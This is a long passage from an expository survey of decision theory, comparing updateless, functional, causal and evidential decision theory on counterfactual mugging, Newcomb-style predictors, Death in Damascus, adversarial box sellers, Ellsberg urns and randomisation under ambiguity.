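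*Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on LessWrong, notes that followers of CDT and EDT would both see the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss. Neither theory is therefore dynamically consistent here, because dynamic consistency requires that a plan judged best in advance still be judged best after the agent learns something. Yudkowsky and Soares point out an awkward result for EDT, that its followers would pay for a blindfold in the Transparent Newcomb problem because they do better when they can't see the million.

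### How updateless choice works

Wei Dai first described the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009). Dai considers an artificial agent whose decisions are the outputs of a program. The agent's environment is a second program, which may call the first in several places. For example, one call might produce the agent's actual choice, while another might produce a Predictor's forecast of that choice. The agent evaluates how the whole second program would run for each possible output of the first.

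McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later version as a calculation in which the observation comes last. The agent begins by giving every possible policy f the score

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E runs over the possible histories of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the value of that history. It keeps the policy with the highest score, f\*. On receiving an input X, it does whatever f\* assigns to X. The observation selects an entry in a table that the agent has already filled in, and it never changes the probabilities the agent used to fill it in.

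Dai applies his method to counterfactual mugging with an agent that starts with $100. If it gives up the money when asked, it ends with nothing if the coin landed on that side and $10,100 if it landed on the other, an average of $5,050. If it keeps the money, it ends with $100 either way. Giving up the money is therefore better by an average of $4,950, the same difference as before. The agent reaches this result even after the Predictor has asked for the money, because it hasn't set the probability of the other side to zero.

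Despite its name, an updateless agent still uses evidence, as another of Dai's examples shows. An agent watches someone draw balls one at a time from an urn containing five red and five white ones. Before each draw, it states the probability of red and is scored for accuracy. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, so the agent's answers change with each ball it sees, exactly as they would if it updated its beliefs. Updating and following the best advance policy lead to different choices when the agent's response to one observation affects what happens in cases where it observes something else.

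Dai's first version chose the best output for the input actually received instead of choosing a whole policy. The two methods can differ when several copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose one copy sees the number 1, another sees the number 2, and they win a prize only if they give different answers. A policy can assign one answer to each number, but a copy that considers only its own number has no basis for choosing an answer. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that selects policies, though they say the difference doesn't affect the problems they discuss. FDT gives the updateless verdict in all the cases above.

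### Paying for what did not happen

An agent facing Nesov's Predictor knows that the coin landed tails. The agent could have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads, and no answer it gives now can change how the coin landed. It is hard to see why anyone should pay money for a possibility they know didn't happen.

Schwarz argues against FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory* with the case of someone who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Under FDT, the person should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to attract blackmailers. Schwarz calls this insane because the blackmail is already under way, so avoiding it "isn't on the table".

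Schwarz also questions the claim that followers of FDT do better. Among agents looking at a full glass box, those who follow CDT leave with $1,000 more. Followers of FDT come out ahead only if the comparison starts before the forecast, because followers of CDT rarely get to see a full box. He accepts that an engineer designing an agent for a lifetime of problems would care about the second comparison, but not that this makes it rational for someone already looking at the million to leave the $1,000.

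In Schwarz's most uncomfortable example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, though he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, the man might well not exist, so FDT tells him to have children. He would give up a happy life to secure an existence he already has. Yudkowsky and Soares claim superiority for FDT only where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand, and they could argue that the father's decision excludes this case. But that restriction would also exclude many realistic cases.

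A symmetrical version of Nesov's problem is harder for the objector. Whichever way the coin lands, the Predictor asks for $100, and afterwards it pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays ends up $9,900 richer every time, and one that always refuses gets nothing. A follower of CDT still refuses, since handing over the money doesn't cause the reward. In Nesov's original, the agent who pays on tails ends up $100 poorer, so the case for paying has to rest on something other than that agent's actual outcome.

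### The reply from prior commitment

Nesov observes that an agent who knew of the game in advance could sign a contract that would cost it $1,000 if it later refused to pay the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational for an agent to bind itself to an act, it is also rational for the agent to behave predictably as though it had. An agent that does this saves the cost of the contract and benefits even when it had no chance to sign one. A commenter on Nesov's post argues that, before the toss, the agent should want to be the sort of person who pays, and that someone who wants to be that sort of person had better pay when the time comes.

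A causalist can agree that a certain character is worth having and still reject the act that follows from it, as in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the causalists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that a rational agent's verdicts may be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that recommend their own continued use, and CDT does not recommend its own. Both camps would sign the contract, so part of their disagreement is about the word "rational".

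Everyday judgements give the reply some support. In Derek Parfit's problem, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take it to the city only if she predicts that it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Yudkowsky and Soares note that this has the same structure as the Transparent Newcomb problem, with rescue in place of the million, yet some philosophers who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Another commenter on Nesov's post imagined a neighbour who, while you are out, spends $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets for a $10,000 prize. He picks the losing ticket and asks for his $100 back. Many people would pay him too. But these cases involve gratitude and continuing relationships, so they are weak evidence about whether to pay a stranger after a coin toss.

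*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives such feelings a larger role. It describes the reason to pay as something like cooperation with one's past self, a consideration separate from decision theory. This makes paying seem less strange, but in counterfactual mugging the past self never made a promise, so a sceptic may doubt that the agent owes it anything.

The reply also needs a rule for how far back the agent should go when it judges its policies. Commenters on Nesov's post discussed a second Predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused to pay the first one. Suppose the agent will meet one of the two, with probability n of meeting No-mega. Paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − n) and refusing is worth $10,000 × n, so paying is better only if n is below about 33%. One commenter asked why, if the agent may take into account that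 it has met Nesov's Predictor and not No-mega, it may not also take into account that the coin landed tails. For Dai's artificial agent, the designer settles this by giving it a starting set of possible worlds to care about. A human being has no such obvious starting point, and whether they should pay can depend on which one they choose.

### The reply from simulation

A different defence of paying doesn't ask the agent to set aside anything it knows. Suppose the Predictor makes its forecast by running a simulation so exact that the agent can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulated one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, begin with what this does to Newcomb's problem. If the agent is the simulation, taking one box causes the Predictor to put in the million. If it is the real agent, taking one box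 forgoes $1,000. With equal credence in each, one-boxing is ahead by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

so CDT recommends it.

The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging. When the coin lands heads, the Predictor needs to know what the agent would do on tails, so it has to show a simulated agent a coin that has landed tails. An agent that sees tails therefore can't conclude that the real coin landed tails. If the Predictor runs the simulation only on heads, the agent is equally likely to be in the simulation or looking at the real coin, and paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. A policy of paying has the same value when calculated before the coin is tossed. The objection no longer applies, because it assumes the agent knows that the $10,000 is out of reach.

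The defence works only if the agent cares what happens to its real counterpart, since a simulated agent will never spend the money. It also depends on how the Predictor works, because a Predictor that relies on statistics about similar people doesn't create anyone the agent might be. Cooper and colleagues suggest that even then the agent should perhaps identify with an accurate forecast, because the forecast matches its behaviour, but this is a much larger step than being unsure which of two identical minds one is.

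A less accurate Predictor complicates the probabilities. Cooper and colleagues model one that is right 75% of the time as tossing a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or fill the box at random. Philosophers disagree about how to count copies in such cases, and on the two main views, the agent's chance of being the simulation is one in four or one in three. Both are high enough for CDT to recommend one-boxing. Cooper and colleagues also prove that if forecasts vary smoothly with the agent's policy, CDT allows the policy that is best to choose in advance, given suitable beliefs about which copy the agent is. CDT may also allow worse policies. When forecasts jump suddenly, in some problems no reasonable way of assigning these beliefs always allows the best policy.

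### Making the observation impossible

If the Predictor in the Transparent Newcomb problem never errs, an agent whose policy is to take both boxes on seeing the million will never see it. If the Predictor is 99% accurate, the policy makes seeing the million unlikely rather than impossible, and about one such agent in a hundred sees it and leaves with $1,001,000.

This doesn't mean that an agent looking at the million could make it vanish by reaching for the other box. When the agent compares policies, it compares complete courses of events. In one, it is disposed to leave the $1,000 and the box is full from the start. In the other, it is disposed to take both and the box is empty from the start. What varies between them is which observation the agent makes in the first place. (What an agent should conclude if it sees the million and takes both boxes anyway, in front of a supposedly perfect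 Predictor, is a separate difficulty.)

Schwarz points out that this makes it misleading to describe FDT as evaluating what would happen if the agent performed an act. A person whose policy of refusal keeps every blackmailer away never refuses anyone, so FDT judges refusing by what happens in situations where no refusal takes place. But if the agent did refuse, then trivially a refusal would take place. He recommends that FDT's defenders say openly that the supposition is about what FDT recommends, not about the act. This is a small concession for updateless choice, because a policy can contain an instruction for a situation that never arises.

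XOR blackmail shows which facts a policy can influence in this way. Suppose an FDT agent receives the letter, refuses to pay and has termites. It concludes that if it had been disposed to pay, the letter would not have come, but it would still have had termites. A CDT agent concludes that the letter would still have come and it would have lost another $1,000, although this requires an infallible Predictor to have made a mistake. EDT treats the letter as given and lets the termites vary with the payment, whereas updateless choice holds the chance of termites fixed and lets the letter vary, because the Predictor's forecast affects who gets a letter but not who gets termites.

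## Predictors that act against the agent, and randomising as an escape

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can do well by being predictable, because the Predictor rewards it for one forecast choice. A steady policy of refusing also defeats the termite blackmailer. Other Predictors use the forecast to harm the agent whichever choice they predict, so the agent does well only if the forecast is wrong.

### Death in Damascus

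Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, introduced the standard example. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, because he knows that their appointment is in Aleppo, and says that he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there. To make this a decision problem, Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, and that a person dies if and only if the book correctly states which city they will be in at the stated time. Death wrote the entries long ago, using very reliable forecasts.

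Suppose the traveller values survival at $1,000,000:

| | Book says Damascus | Book says Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Neither row dominates, so a follower of CDT needs a probability for what the book says, which was unnecessary in Newcomb's problem. Call the probability of Damascus q. The traveller can't affect the book, so:

U(stay) = 1,000,000 × (1 − q)

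U(flee) = 1,000,000 × q

Fleeing is better if q is above one half. But the traveller knows how good the forecasts are, so q rises with his confidence that he will stay. If he is 90% sure of staying, he is about 90% sure that the book says Damascus, so fleeing looks worth $900,000 and staying $100,000. He therefore decides to flee, but then he becomes almost sure that the book says Aleppo, and staying looks better. Philosophers call this decision instability. EDT doesn't have this problem here, because choosing either city would lead him to expect Death there, and the two options are equally bad.

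Yudkowsky and Soares use an asymmetric version in which Death never errs and fleeing costs $1,000, since most people would rather spend their last night with their families than travelling. The traveller will die either way, so he should stay and save the $1,000, as both EDT and FDT recommend. A follower of CDT still switches back and forth between staying and fleeing. Yudkowsky and Soares list four ways this could end. He could go on believing that he will stay even as he rides to Aleppo, or keep revising his beliefs until Death arrives. He could give up after some number of rounds and go to whichever city the latest calculation favours. Or he could become just uncertain enough about his own choice that neither city looks better.

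James Joyce defends the last of these. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, describes the usual procedure for reaching such a state, known as deliberational dynamics. The traveller starts with some probability of choosing each act and calculates what each is worth according to CDT. He then raises the probability of the better-looking act a little, without going all the way to certainty, and calculates again. In Newcomb's problem, this process ends with the agent certain of taking both boxes. In the asymmetric Damascus problem it ends when

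1,000,000 × (1 − q) = 1,000,000 × q − 1,000

which gives q = 0.5005. The traveller is then 50.05% confident of staying, and each city looks worth $499,500.

Causalists disagree about what the traveller should do next. According to Lu, William Harper thought that he must choose at random with these probabilities, whereas Joyce lets him pick either city by any arbitrary tie-breaker. If Death can forecast the result, the traveller dies under either proposal, and about half the time he also wastes $1,000 on the journey. He calculates that he has a roughly even chance of survival, although he is certain that Death will be wherever he goes.

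### The adversarial offer

A causalist can reply that the traveller was doomed from the start, so his decision theory isn't to blame for his death. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) answers with a problem in which the agent can avoid any loss. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer can't make his choice unpredictable to her by randomising.

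Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of containing $3, so on average it is worth $0.75 and he loses $0.25. EDT therefore recommends buying nothing.

CDT uses the probability that a box contains money before taking the purchase into account. Let p1 and p2 be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p0 his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. These add up to 1. Then:

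P(money in box 1) = p0 + p2

P(money in box 2) = p0 + p1

The two probabilities add up to 1 + p0, so at least one of them must be one half or more. The corresponding box looks worth at least $1.50 to a follower of CDT, so he buys it, expecting a profit of at least $0.50. Once he has paid, he takes his own choice into account and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

Causalists say two-boxers end up poorer because they never had the chance of a million. That explanation works less well here, because every buyer could have kept his dollar. A causalist can reply that a better purchase was always available, since at least one box is always full, but the buyer has no reliable way to pick a full one. Anyone who can forecast such buyers can also earn money by making this offer, whereas nobody has much reason to stage Newcomb's problem.

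Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the expected loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. The seller made her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. On Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event, so he expects to lose $0.25 on it and pays the $0.20 to avoid it. He would have lost nothing if he had refused both offers. Philosophers call an arrangement that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

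In Newcomb's problem, a causalist who would have committed in advance to taking one box can still justify taking both, because the agent can no longer causally influence the forecast once the Predictor has made it. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday. His view changes only because he is now making Tuesday's choice.

He could avoid the certain loss by following on Tuesday the policy that CDT would have favoured on Monday. But this wouldn't help with the original offer, which involves only one decision. It would also make his choices depend on whether he had faced an earlier decision, however trivial. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, has its brain scanned by a Predictor on Friday, and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent follows the policy that CDT favoured on Thursday, it takes one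 box on Saturday, but only because it had a decision to make about a peppermint before the scan.

### Whether such a Predictor could exist

The seller can profit with less than 75% accuracy. If she knows that the buyer will take one of the boxes, guessing which one gives her 50% accuracy, and anything higher is enough if she adjusts the prize. With 55% accuracy, she could make the prize $2.10 instead of $3. At least one box would then look worth $1.05 or more to the buyer, but the box he bought would be worth only about $0.95 on average.

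Many people are at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict its choice perfectly.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives a reason to doubt that unstable problems can arise in practice. He thinks Newcomb's problem could arise, because a Predictor could sort people into categories, record how often each group takes one box, and predict well enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. He has doubts about Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem, in which the opaque box holds $100 if the Predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the other box is always empty. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, the agent must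 bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| Plan | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

The last plan beats the first by $50 in each column, and the second beats the third by the same amount. That leaves the second and last plans. Both involve betting that the forecast was wrong, and the better one is always the one that does the opposite of what the Predictor forecast. An agent who uses CDT to choose between them is in the same position as the traveller.

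Neal imagines a participant who can press a button to switch the registered choice between one box and two until time runs out. Someone who keeps changing their mind may end up with a choice that depends on exactly when they last pressed the button. The Predictor is unlikely to be able to forecast that choice from statistics about similar people, so the participant has no good reason to believe the advertised accuracy applies to them. Neal concludes that the problem could arise only if the Predictor simulated people's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. Even then, he argues, CDT gives a sensible answer once the agent resolves the instability.

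A buyer who wavered between the two boxes until the last moment might be unpredictable for the same reason. But the insurance problem requires a Predictor who is right more than 75% of the time, while the seller can profit from any advantage over guessing. People often fail to be unpredictable even when they try, as the rock-paper-scissors program shows. The argument is also weak for a deterministic program, because the seller can reproduce its wavering step by step.

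Lu raises a similar doubt about Death, arguing that a perfect simulation of the traveller's reasoning would end in indifference, as his own does, and so couldn't reveal a choice he then makes for no reason. This may be true of the reasoning, but something still has to break the tie. Neal's example is choosing by whether the digits of one's phone number add up to an even number. Few people know the answer before they work it out, but a Predictor who knew the number and the method could do the sum first.

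### Tossing a coin

If the traveller lets a fair coin that Death can't forecast decide where he goes, he has an even chance of survival whatever is written in the book. Merely not knowing what he will do doesn't protect him. With such a coin, the problem becomes a version of matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Either player can secure an even chance of winning by choosing a side at random.

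How much randomising helps depends on what the Predictor knows. Suppose Death knows the probabilities the traveller will use but not how the coin will land. If the traveller stays with probability s, Death does best to wait in the likelier city, and then:

Chance of survival = the smaller of s and 1 − s

A coin weighted 80 to 20 gives the traveller a 20% chance of survival, and a fair coin gives him 50%, the most he can get. A fair coin is also best when fleeing costs $1,000, with an expected value of $499,500. Cooper and colleagues model Predictors of this general kind with a function from the agent's probabilities to the Predictor's. They allow randomising partly because the version of CDT they study works badly without it.

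If Death also knows how the coin will land, tossing it is no better than choosing a city outright. The same is true if the traveller uses a computer's pseudorandom numbers, which look random but follow from a starting value by fixed rules, and Death knows the starting value and the rules.

Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) adds a merchant who charges a small fee for a coin that even Death can't predict. When fleeing is free, the CDT values of staying and fleeing add up to $1,000,000 whatever the value of q, so at least one of them is $500,000 or more. The coin is worth $500,000 minus the fee, so CDT never recommends buying it. The same arithmetic makes one of the seller's boxes look like a bargain. Yudkowsky and Soares get the same result when fleeing costs $1,000 and the coin costs $1. At the point of indifference, each city looks worth $499,500 and the coin looks worth $499,499. The traveller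 turns down a real chance of living to save $1, although he believes he will certainly die without the coin.

Lu defends the refusal. If the traveller can randomise in his head, or toss the penny he was going to pay with, he has no reason to pay the merchant. If he can't, Lu still thinks the coin isn't worth buying. He compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. In the first case, the goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles and face until the last moment, and everyone agrees the kicker should use the gadget. In the second, the goalkeeper decides as the kicker walks onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu says the gadget now gives the kicker nothing but a scar, and that Death is like the goalkeeper in the second case.

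The first defence works against the merchant's fee if Death really can't predict the free method. The second is harder to accept. If the goalkeeper still saves 99% of ordinary kicks with his eyes closed, kickers who use the gadget score about fifty times as often as those who don't. Lu concedes that causalists will do badly against Death if they can't randomise for free, and blames their situation, but the merchant has offered the traveller a way to improve it.

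### Predictors who punish randomising

Nozick stipulated that the Predictor in Newcomb's problem leaves the opaque box empty if the agent randomises. Neal considers this stipulation as unmotivated as a rule against using logarithms while deliberating. In the adversarial offer, however, the seller is trying to make money, so she has a motive to deter randomising. A buyer who could choose between the boxes with a fair coin she couldn't forecast would gain at least $0.50 on average.

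CDT by itself doesn't require him to toss the coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that he never strictly prefers tossing to buying a box outright, and considers it only when the boxes look equally good. He could instead break such ties alphabetically, and then the seller could predict his choice. If one box always contained an extra cent, there might be no tie to break.

Some causalists therefore add a requirement that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best to an agent who is sure of making it. None of the buyer's three original options is ratifiable. If he is sure he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he is sure he will buy neither, both look full, so buying one looks better. If he has an unpredictable coin, an even toss between the boxes is the only ratifiable option, and it earns him money.

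The seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomise. No option is then ratifiable, since a buyer who is sure he will toss the coin expects to find nothing in either box. This doesn't guarantee her a profit, because a buyer who suspects that the boxes are empty may keep his dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a more effective seller, who watches for a coin toss and removes the money if she sees one. Tossing the coin now causes the boxes to be empty, so CDT rejects it and the buyer buys a box as before.

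Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider combining CDT with a credal set and the worst-case rule. Suppose the buyer's credal set includes one distribution that gives box 1 only a 25% chance of containing money, and another that gives box 2 the same chance. Each box is then worth $0.75 at worst, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where the second box adds $1,000 under every distribution. Under the same rule, the traveller would buy the merchant's coin if his credal set includes distributions that make Death almost certain to be in Damascus and others that make Aleppo almost certain. Each city then has a terrible worst case, but the coin gives him an even chance of avoiding Death under every distribution.

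A buyer who follows EDT uses the same 25% to reject each box, but gets that figure from the accuracy of the seller's forecasts. A buyer with this credal set would reject both boxes even if the seller had filled them without forecasting anything.

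## Nature that picks the worst case, and why the order of moves matters

Death and the seller of boxes had forecast the agent's choice. An agent who follows the worst-case rule can act as if it faced such an opponent even when nobody has forecast anything. The standard example is an urn of unknown composition, which Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961.

Suppose the urn holds ten balls, each black or yellow, and the agent knows nothing else about the mix. Someone will draw one ball at random. A bet on black pays 1 if the ball is black and 0 otherwise, and a bet on yellow pays 1 if it is yellow. If the urn holds k black balls, the bets have expected payoffs of k/10 and 1 − k/10. The agent treats every k from 0 to 10 as admissible, so the worst-case rule gives:

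Value of betting on black = min over k of k/10 = 0, reached at k = 0

Value of betting on yellow = min over k of (1 − k/10) = 0, reached at k = 10

The first value assumes that the urn has no black balls, and the second that it has no yellow ones. No single urn can meet both assumptions. For any actual urn, the two expected payoffs add up to 1, but these two values add up to 0. Like the weather in the stallholder's calculation, the urn's contents seem to depend on the choice, although someone filled the urn before the agent arrived.

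The effect shrinks as the agent learns more about the urn. If the agent knows there are at least three balls of each colour, each bet is worth 0.3 and the two values add up to 0.6. If it knows the exact mix, they add up to 1 and the choice of bet no longer seems to affect the urn.

Ellsberg observed that many people prefer a bet with known odds to either bet on such an urn. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) use a second urn with 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and let people bet on white instead. No single belief about the unknown urn justifies betting on white, because at least one of the unknown urn's two colours must have a chance of 50% or more. The worst-case rule does justify it, because white has a 49% chance of winning, while the worst-case chance for either bet on the unknown urn is 0.

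### Who moves first

Howard Raiffa answered Ellsberg in the same year with a coin. The agent tosses it and bets on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Whatever the urn holds, the expected payoff is

0.5 × k/10 + 0.5 × (1 − k/10) = 0.5

An agent with a fair coin can therefore always do better than the 49% bet. But if nature is an opponent, this result depends on when nature moves.

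| Order of moves | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The agent names a colour, then nature fills the urn | 0 |
| The agent announces the coin plan, nature fills the urn, then the coin lands | 0.5 |
| Nature fills the urn, then the agent adopts the coin plan and the coin lands | 0.5 |
| The coin lands, the agent bets as it dictates, then nature fills the urn | 0 |

Nature benefits from knowing how the coin landed but not from knowing the plan, just as Death gains nothing by knowing that the traveller will toss a fair coin. In the second and third rows, nature has to choose one urn for both heads and tails, so the agent gets the average over the two results for whichever urn makes that average lowest. In the last row, nature chooses a separate urn for each result, so the agent gets the average of the lowest value for heads and the lowest value for tails. The first average can never be smaller than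 the second, and here they are 0.5 and 0.

With a real urn, the time of the toss doesn't affect the agent's chance of winning, provided that the coin and the urn are independent. "Nature moves last" means that the urn may depend on the coin. An agent who knows nothing about the mix has no reason to think it does, so ignorance of the urn is not enough to justify valuing the coin plan at 0.

Some economists nevertheless build models in which timing matters. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, imagine someone who knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing and can bet on either city reaching 20°C. If she tosses a coin to choose between the bets before the weather is determined, she still ends up with an uncertain bet, and she now has to worry about the weather in both cities. In their model she never values this lottery above the better of the two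 bets. A coin tossed after the weather is determined can be worth more to her, because it evens out her payoff across the possible weather outcomes. Bade (2022), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, describes a model by Ke and Zhang in which the value of a hedge depends on whether the agent pictures nature as moving before or after the coin toss.

### When the coin has landed

A second weak point in Raiffa's argument is that the coin helps only an agent who sticks to its plan. Suppose the agent can also take a sure payoff of 0.4 instead of betting. It plans to toss the coin, which is worth 0.5, and the coin lands heads. Under the plan, it should now bet on black. But the toss gave it no information about the urn, and if it applies the worst-case rule again, betting on black is still worth 0. It would rather take the 0.4, or better yet, toss the coin again. Kuzmics and colleagues note that it could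 go on doing this forever.

Bade proves that this conflict is general. Her theorem concerns an agent with three properties:

- It is dynamically consistent, so it carries out whatever plan looked best in advance.
- It is averse to ambiguity in the weak sense that it never dislikes mixing two acts it ranks equally.
- Learning how an independent coin landed does not change how it ranks bets on anything else.

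Such an agent must rank acts by expected utility with a single probability distribution. The urn example shows why. If the coin plan is best in advance, consistency requires the agent to prefer black to the sure 0.4 once it sees heads. If seeing heads doesn't change how the agent ranks the two, it must have preferred black before the toss as well. But the worst-case rule ranks the sure 0.4 above black before the toss.

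An agent who wants to keep the worst-case rule must therefore give up one of the other two properties. It can let the coin change its ranking, so that heads makes black attractive without telling it anything about the urn. Bade shows that the choices of a consistent agent who can randomise are always also optimal for someone with a single probability distribution, so an observer could never detect its attitude to ambiguity. Or it can abandon consistency for coin tosses alone and keep it for evidence about the world. Bade favours this compromise, which she calls semi-consistency. A semi-consistent agent foresees that it won't obey the coin, so it takes the 0.4. This leaves room for ambiguity aversion to show in behaviour, but it costs the agent 0.1 on average whatever the urn contains. (Evidence about the urn itself creates further trouble for the worst-case rule, even without a coin.)

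The agent can avoid the problem by having someone else toss the coin and place the bet. The hedge is then a single option that the agent cannot revise after choosing it. In an experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues that offered this option, 37% of the people who got no further explanation still chose the 49% bet.

A market price can serve the same purpose as a coin. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) gives an example similar to this one, with slightly different numbers. A trader may buy or sell at most one unit of an asset that will be worth either $0 or $2. The trader thinks the chance of $2 is between 25% and 75%, so the asset's expected value is between $0.50 and $1.50. If the price is already known to be $1.20, buying loses $0.70 on average in the worst case and selling loses $0.30, so the trader does neither. The same holds at every price between $0.50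 and $1.50. Economists have used this kind of caution to explain why many people stay out of the stock market.

Now suppose the trader must commit before learning the price, by leaving an instruction that says what to do at each one. Prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $2 and carry no information about the asset. The trader could write its usual caution into the instruction and stay out between $0.50 and $1.50. Or it could buy whenever the price is below $1 and sell whenever it is above. Compared with the cautious instruction, the second one buys an extra unit a quarter of the time, at an average price of $0.75, and sells an extra unit a quarter of the time, at an average of $1.25. If the asset turns out to be worth V, the extra profit is

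0.25 × (V − 0.75) + 0.25 × (1.25 − V) = $0.125

V cancels out, so the bolder instruction is better whatever the asset is worth, and the worst-case rule prefers it. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a much more general version of this result, in which the trader may also be uncertain how prices relate to values. With the same credal set, a trader looks timid if it decides after seeing the price and quite ordinary if it decides before.

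### The fixed-fact test

These examples suggest a test for whether a choice requires the facts to respond to it. It does unless the choice is at least as good as every available alternative under a single state of the facts, or a single probability distribution over such states, that stays the same whichever option the agent considers.

Without a coin, the worst-case rule takes the sure 0.4, since each bet is worth 0 in its worst case. This choice fails the test because one of the bets always pays at least 0.5 on average. Betting on black does if the urn has five or more black balls, and betting on yellow does if it has five or fewer. Assigning probabilities to different urns doesn't help, because only the average number of black balls matters. So taking the 0.4 makes sense only if the urn can be bad for black when the agent considers black and bad for yellow when it considers yellow.

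With a coin among the options, the rule chooses the toss, and the toss passes. The reason is John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies to zero-sum games in which both players have finitely many options and may randomise. For the urn it says:

max over plans of (min over urns) = min over urns of (max over plans) = 0.5

On the left-hand side, the agent can guarantee itself 0.5 by tossing the coin. On the right, nature can limit the agent to 0.5 by filling the urn with five balls of each colour. Wald called such a distribution least favourable. Against this urn, black, yellow and the coin all yield 0.5, while the sure payoff is 0.4. An agent who tosses the coin therefore acts like someone certain that the urn is evenly mixed, and we don't need to imagine an urn that reacts. Wald also pointed out that in a game like this neither player gains by learning the other's strategy, so it no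 longer matters who plans first.

Greinecker and Kuzmics cite a lemma of David Pearce that connects failing the test with losing to a coin. In a finite game, a strategy is a best reply to some fixed, possibly randomised, strategy of the opponent exactly when no randomised alternative beats it against everything the opponent might do. The 0.4 therefore fails the test because the coin beats it in every urn. The idea goes back to *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald 1947), which showed under weak conditions that a statistician loses nothing by considering only procedures that are optimal for some prior distribution. *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics 2017) concludes that someone who follows Wald's approach always chooses like an expected-utility maximiser, even when using the worst-case rule.

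Bade's proof of the corresponding result uses geometry, which the urn can illustrate. Each plan is a point whose coordinates are its payoffs if all the balls are black and if all are yellow. Betting on black is (1, 0), betting on yellow is (0, 1) and the sure payoff is (0.4, 0.4). Randomising among these gives the points in the triangle between them, and the fair coin is at (0.5, 0.5), on the edge joining the two bets. No point in the triangle is better than the coin in both coordinates. A straight line through (0.5, 0.5) therefore separates the triangle from every pair that is better in both, and the slope of the line gives the probabilities that make the coin optimal, in this case one half each. The sure payoff is the corner below that edge, and no probabilities make it optimal.

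Some choices pass without a coin flip. The stallholder's half-and-half load passes because it ties with the full loads when the chance of rain is 50%, and it serves the same purpose as the coin in the urn example.

When the options are unlimited, even a perfect random device doesn't always remove the advantage of moving second. In one of Wald's examples, two players each name a positive whole number, and the larger number wins 1 from the other player. Whatever distribution one player uses, an opponent who knows that distribution can name a number large enough to win almost every time. The player who reveals a strategy first can therefore guarantee nothing better than a loss of 1.

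### Why a Predictor is different

One-boxing fails the test because taking both boxes does better against any fixed contents of the opaque box. The sure 0.4 also fails, although neither bet alone beats it in every urn, because tossing a coin to choose between the bets does. An agent following the worst-case rule switches to the coin once one is available, whereas a follower of EDT still takes one box when offered a coin. No credal set over the contents can make the worst-case rule recommend one-boxing. The argument for one-boxing needs contents that vary with the choice, and an adversary who may only pick among fixed contents can't provide that. Infra-Bayesianism therefore has to add something to the worst-case rule before it can represent a Predictor.

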